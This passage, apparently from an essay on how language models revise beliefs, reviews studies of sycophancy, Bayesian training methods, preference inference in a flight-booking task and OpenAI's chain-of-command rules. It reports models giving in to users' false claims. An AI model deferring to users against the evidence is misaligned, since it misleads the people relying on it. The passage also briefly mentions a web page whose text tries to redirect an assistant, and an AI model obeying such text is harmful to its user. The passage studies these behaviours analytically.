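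Another experiment tested whether the models were trying to please the user. The model was told either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. In both conditions, it was also told that its score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim moved the answers by about the same amount in both. This supports the view that the models treat an opinion as stronger evidence than it is, although training could also have made them agree out of habit, whether or not the user will see the answer.

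To look for a mechanism shared by giving in to users and learning from reliable sources, they tested two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each, they set to zero the 1,000 weights that most supported giving in to users, about one weight in ten million. The models gave in less often and kept most of their general abilities, but also learned less from reliable sources, including when the source would have corrected an error. Selecting weights from examples of learning from reliable sources instead produced a set that overlapped with the first by about a third. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85 per cent, so the two behaviours share only part of their mechanism.

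This result is worrying for a value learner because the test questions were about facts, and users do not have the special authority on facts that Ana has on whether she likes trains. Training a model to give way less to users on chemistry could also make it less responsive to Ana about her own preferences, and the study does not measure whether that happens.

### An opinion as evidence

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compared how models changed their minds with the changes Bayes' rule prescribes. Models judged whether an action was moral, whether it was acceptable in a given culture, or how a conversation would end. Each model estimated the probability of an outcome given some evidence, then estimated it again after the prompt said that a named third party expected the outcome, and again after the prompt said "I" expected it. The third-party version serves as a control, because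 anyone's opinion may carry some information.

The values in the table are changes in log odds, which convert into odds factors of the kind described earlier if the logarithms are natural. The second column gives the effect of a third party's opinion, and the third column gives the extra effect when the opinion is the user's.

| Model | Third party's opinion | Extra effect of the user |
|---|---|---|
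| GPT-4o mini | × 1.38 | × 1.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | × 1.09 | × 1.07 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | × 0.92 | × 1.87 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) | × 0.96 | × 3.20 |
| The same after BayesSFT | × 1.93 | × 1.13 |
| The same after BayesDPO | × 1.34 | × 1.50 |

If a model initially gives a claim a probability of 0.3, these factors imply that a user's endorsement raises it to 0.39 for GPT-4o mini and 0.58 for the smallest Llama. The larger commercial models therefore shift only partway toward an opinion, well short of the acceptance that the success postulate requires. But some of the third-party effects, including Claude Haiku 4.5's, were not statistically significant, and all the models are small or have since been surpassed by newer ones.

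Atwell and colleagues propose two training methods, BayesSFT and BayesDPO. A model first states its prior and how likely the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false, and Bayes' rule then gives the answer consistent with these estimates. BayesSFT trains the model on its most consistent answers. BayesDPO shows it two answers and marks the more consistent one as preferred, so the preference comes from Bayes' rule instead of a person's taste. Both methods reduced the special influence of the user. After BayesSFT, however, the third party's opinion moved the model much more than before, and the combined effect fell only from a factor of 3.2 to 2.2. Much of the deference seems to have shifted from the user to other people.

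Their second measure, distance from the Bayesian answer, is flawed because that answer takes into account the evidence but not the user's opinion. A model already at the Bayesian answer would move away from it by responding to the opinion at all. When a model had reacted too weakly to the evidence, the opinion often pushed it closer to the Bayesian answer, which Atwell and colleagues call being right for the wrong reason. But if the user knows something about the question, as Ana does about her travel, some of that push may be justified.

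The same method could train a model to satisfy the AGM postulates. A developer would generate two responses to a correction and prefer the one whose stated beliefs form a proper revision. The VAL-Bench proposal to infer entrenchment from disagreement in training text could help decide which old beliefs the model should keep. But the success postulate would be a bad target. If the input is the user's claim, the preferred response always agrees with her, so training would reward the behaviour that Shapira and colleagues measure as sycophancy. If the input is only that she made the claim, any response that acknowledges what she said satisfies success, so the postulate gives no basis for preferring one such response over another. Relative success would also be a bad target, because it would reward stubbornness as much as agreement and penalise a model for becoming undecided.

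### Inferring a traveller's preferences over several rounds

A model can also learn about a user from her choices, without her stating any claim. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), models recommended flights to simulated travellers. Each of the 624 travellers gave fixed weights to departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then saw which one the traveller chose. After each round, it also made recommendations for 100 new sets of flights, without feedback.

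For comparison, a Bayesian program kept a probability for every possible set of weights and updated it after each choice. It recommended the right flight 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five. Guessing would give 33 per cent. Human participants improved from 39 to 47 per cent. The best of the untrained models, Llama 3 70B, improved from 45 to 58 per cent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45 to 51. Most of the others hardly improved after the first round. Neither running thirty rounds instead of five nor telling the models to reason step by step changed this pattern.

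Most of these models learned almost nothing from seeing four more choices, whereas the success postulate would make them update too much on each new one. Every model in the study dates from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models in two ways. One used examples from an assistant that always recommended the right flight, and the other used examples from the Bayesian program, including its wrong guesses in the early rounds. The table gives accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

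| Model | Untrained | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37, 37 | 50, 61 | 57, 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36, 38 | 48, 62 | 57, 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37, 37 | 43, 53 | 55, 68 |

Models trained on the Bayesian program's educated guesses improved more than models trained on the right answers. Qiu and colleagues had expected this because they thought imitating the guesses would teach a model to stay uncertain and keep updating. The trained models also did better at recommending hotels and at a web shopping task with real products, where a Bayesian program would be hard to write.

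A follow-up study bears more directly on whether the latest evidence outweighs earlier evidence. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) shuffled the evidence from the first four rounds and found no significant change in how often the trained models agreed with the Bayesian program. Replacing one of the traveller's choices with a random one also made no significant difference to agreement, but replacing three lowered it.

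These results suggest that the trained models accumulate evidence rather than favour the newest choice. However, a traveller with fixed weights who always picks her best flight never contradicts herself, so shuffling her choices doesn't create a conflict between an early and a late one. The random choices do create conflicts, but Tsvilodub and colleagues infer from the shuffling result that the position of those choices does not matter. A direct test would put the same contradictory choice in the first round for some travellers and in the last round for others. It would also need travellers who change their minds, since a learner that ignores order would adapt to them too slowly.

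### Published rules for conflicting instructions

Developers also publish rules for how their models should respond to instructions. The best known are in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which tells models to resolve conflicts by a chain of command. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the order of authority since September 2025 has been root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nothing in a conversation can override root rules. The February 2025 version of *Model Spec* had a tie-breaking rule for conflicts within one level, which *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, summarises as favouring explicit instructions over implicit ones, then later over earlier.

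Applied to Ana, with her employer as the developer, the chain of command gives these results.

| Earlier instruction | Later instruction | Which one the assistant follows |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: "Book trains." | Ana: "Book flights." | The later one |
| Ana: "Book trains." | Ana remarks that flying is quick. | The earlier one, which is explicit |
| Employer: "Book only flights." | Ana: "Book trains." | The employer's |
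| Ana: "Book trains." | A web page contains the text "Book flights." | Ana's |

The first row is the success postulate for instructions. The second departs from it, since a hint does not override a clear order, however recent the hint is. "Later over earlier" also does not specify how much of the old instruction survives. If Ana makes flights her first choice and then asks for trains ahead of flights, the rule does not determine whether flights should still come before buses, and the rules for repeated revision differed on this point.

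The third row ranks sources by their authority to direct the assistant, although it resembles a credible set that depends on the source. Credibility-limited revision, by contrast, rejects inputs that are too hard to believe, and trust-sensitive revision limits a source to what it can judge. The employer outranks Ana even if it knows nothing about her tastes, so the assistant can fully believe that she prefers trains while it books the flight. Authority and credibility are easier to confuse in the last row, because a web page can be a good source of facts without having any right to give orders. An update in October 2025 allows exceptions, in which a model may treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority if this fits what the user intends.

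OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that benefiting humanity is its own goal, and that it wants its models to follow the chain of command rather than pursue that goal autonomously. This is nearly the reverse of value learning. An assistant that follows the chain still has to infer what Ana means by an order, but it does not need a settled view of her preferences to know whose order counts. A further update in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. A request built on a false claim calls for a different response from a change of instruction, since Ana can decide which trip the assistant books but not whether a railway line is open.

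A published rule describes what a company intends. OpenAI acknowledges in the 2025 document that its production models do not yet fully reflect it.

### From outputs to beliefs

The evidence in the experiments on contradiction consists of model outputs. If Sonnet 5 changes its answer after a user objects, it may have changed its estimate of what is true, or it may produce the user's answer while something in the network still favours the old one. Shapira and colleagues grant that they cannot establish what a model thinks beyond what it says. Their test with a private grader reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it. Atwell and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a model's beliefs as the probabilities it states when asked.

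On that definition a model may not have one set of beliefs. Atwell and colleagues asked models for probabilities directly and also asked how many times out of ten they would call the claim true. The typical distance from the Bayesian answer was 0.20 with the first question and 0.42 with the second for GPT-4o mini, and 0.27 and 0.50 for Claude Haiku 4.5. AGM's postulates apply to a single belief set before and after an input. If the answer depends on how an experimenter asks, a model could appear to satisfy the success postulate with one question and violate it with another.

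Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the Bayesian program's beliefs about the traveller from the model's internal activity. The probes worked from the middle layers onwards and worked better in the model trained on Bayesian guesses. Inserting a different belief into those layers changed the recommendations somewhat. This is better evidence of a belief than a probe alone, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. But no single layer or position in the text accounted for the whole effect, and the model's choices were no closer to the Bayesian ones where the probe recovered a more accurate belief.

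Even these decoded beliefs are probabilities for four separate features of a flight, not an ordering of complete hypotheses. Grove's theorem would supply an ordering only if the model's revisions satisfied the AGM postulates, and we can't assume they do, so there may be no ordering that fits the model's old and new answers.

A learner could also write its beliefs down. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains Llama-3.1-8B to imitate a Bayesian program that updates a belief about what a user values after every answer, then asks the question it expects to be most informative. One version of the model learns only the program's actions, and the other also learns to write out the belief before acting. For Ana's assistant, such a record could list her six possible orders with a weight for each, and an engineer could check every change to it against success or any other postulate.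 The engineer would still have to test whether the assistant's bookings follow from the record, for instance by editing the weights in it and seeing whether the bookings change.
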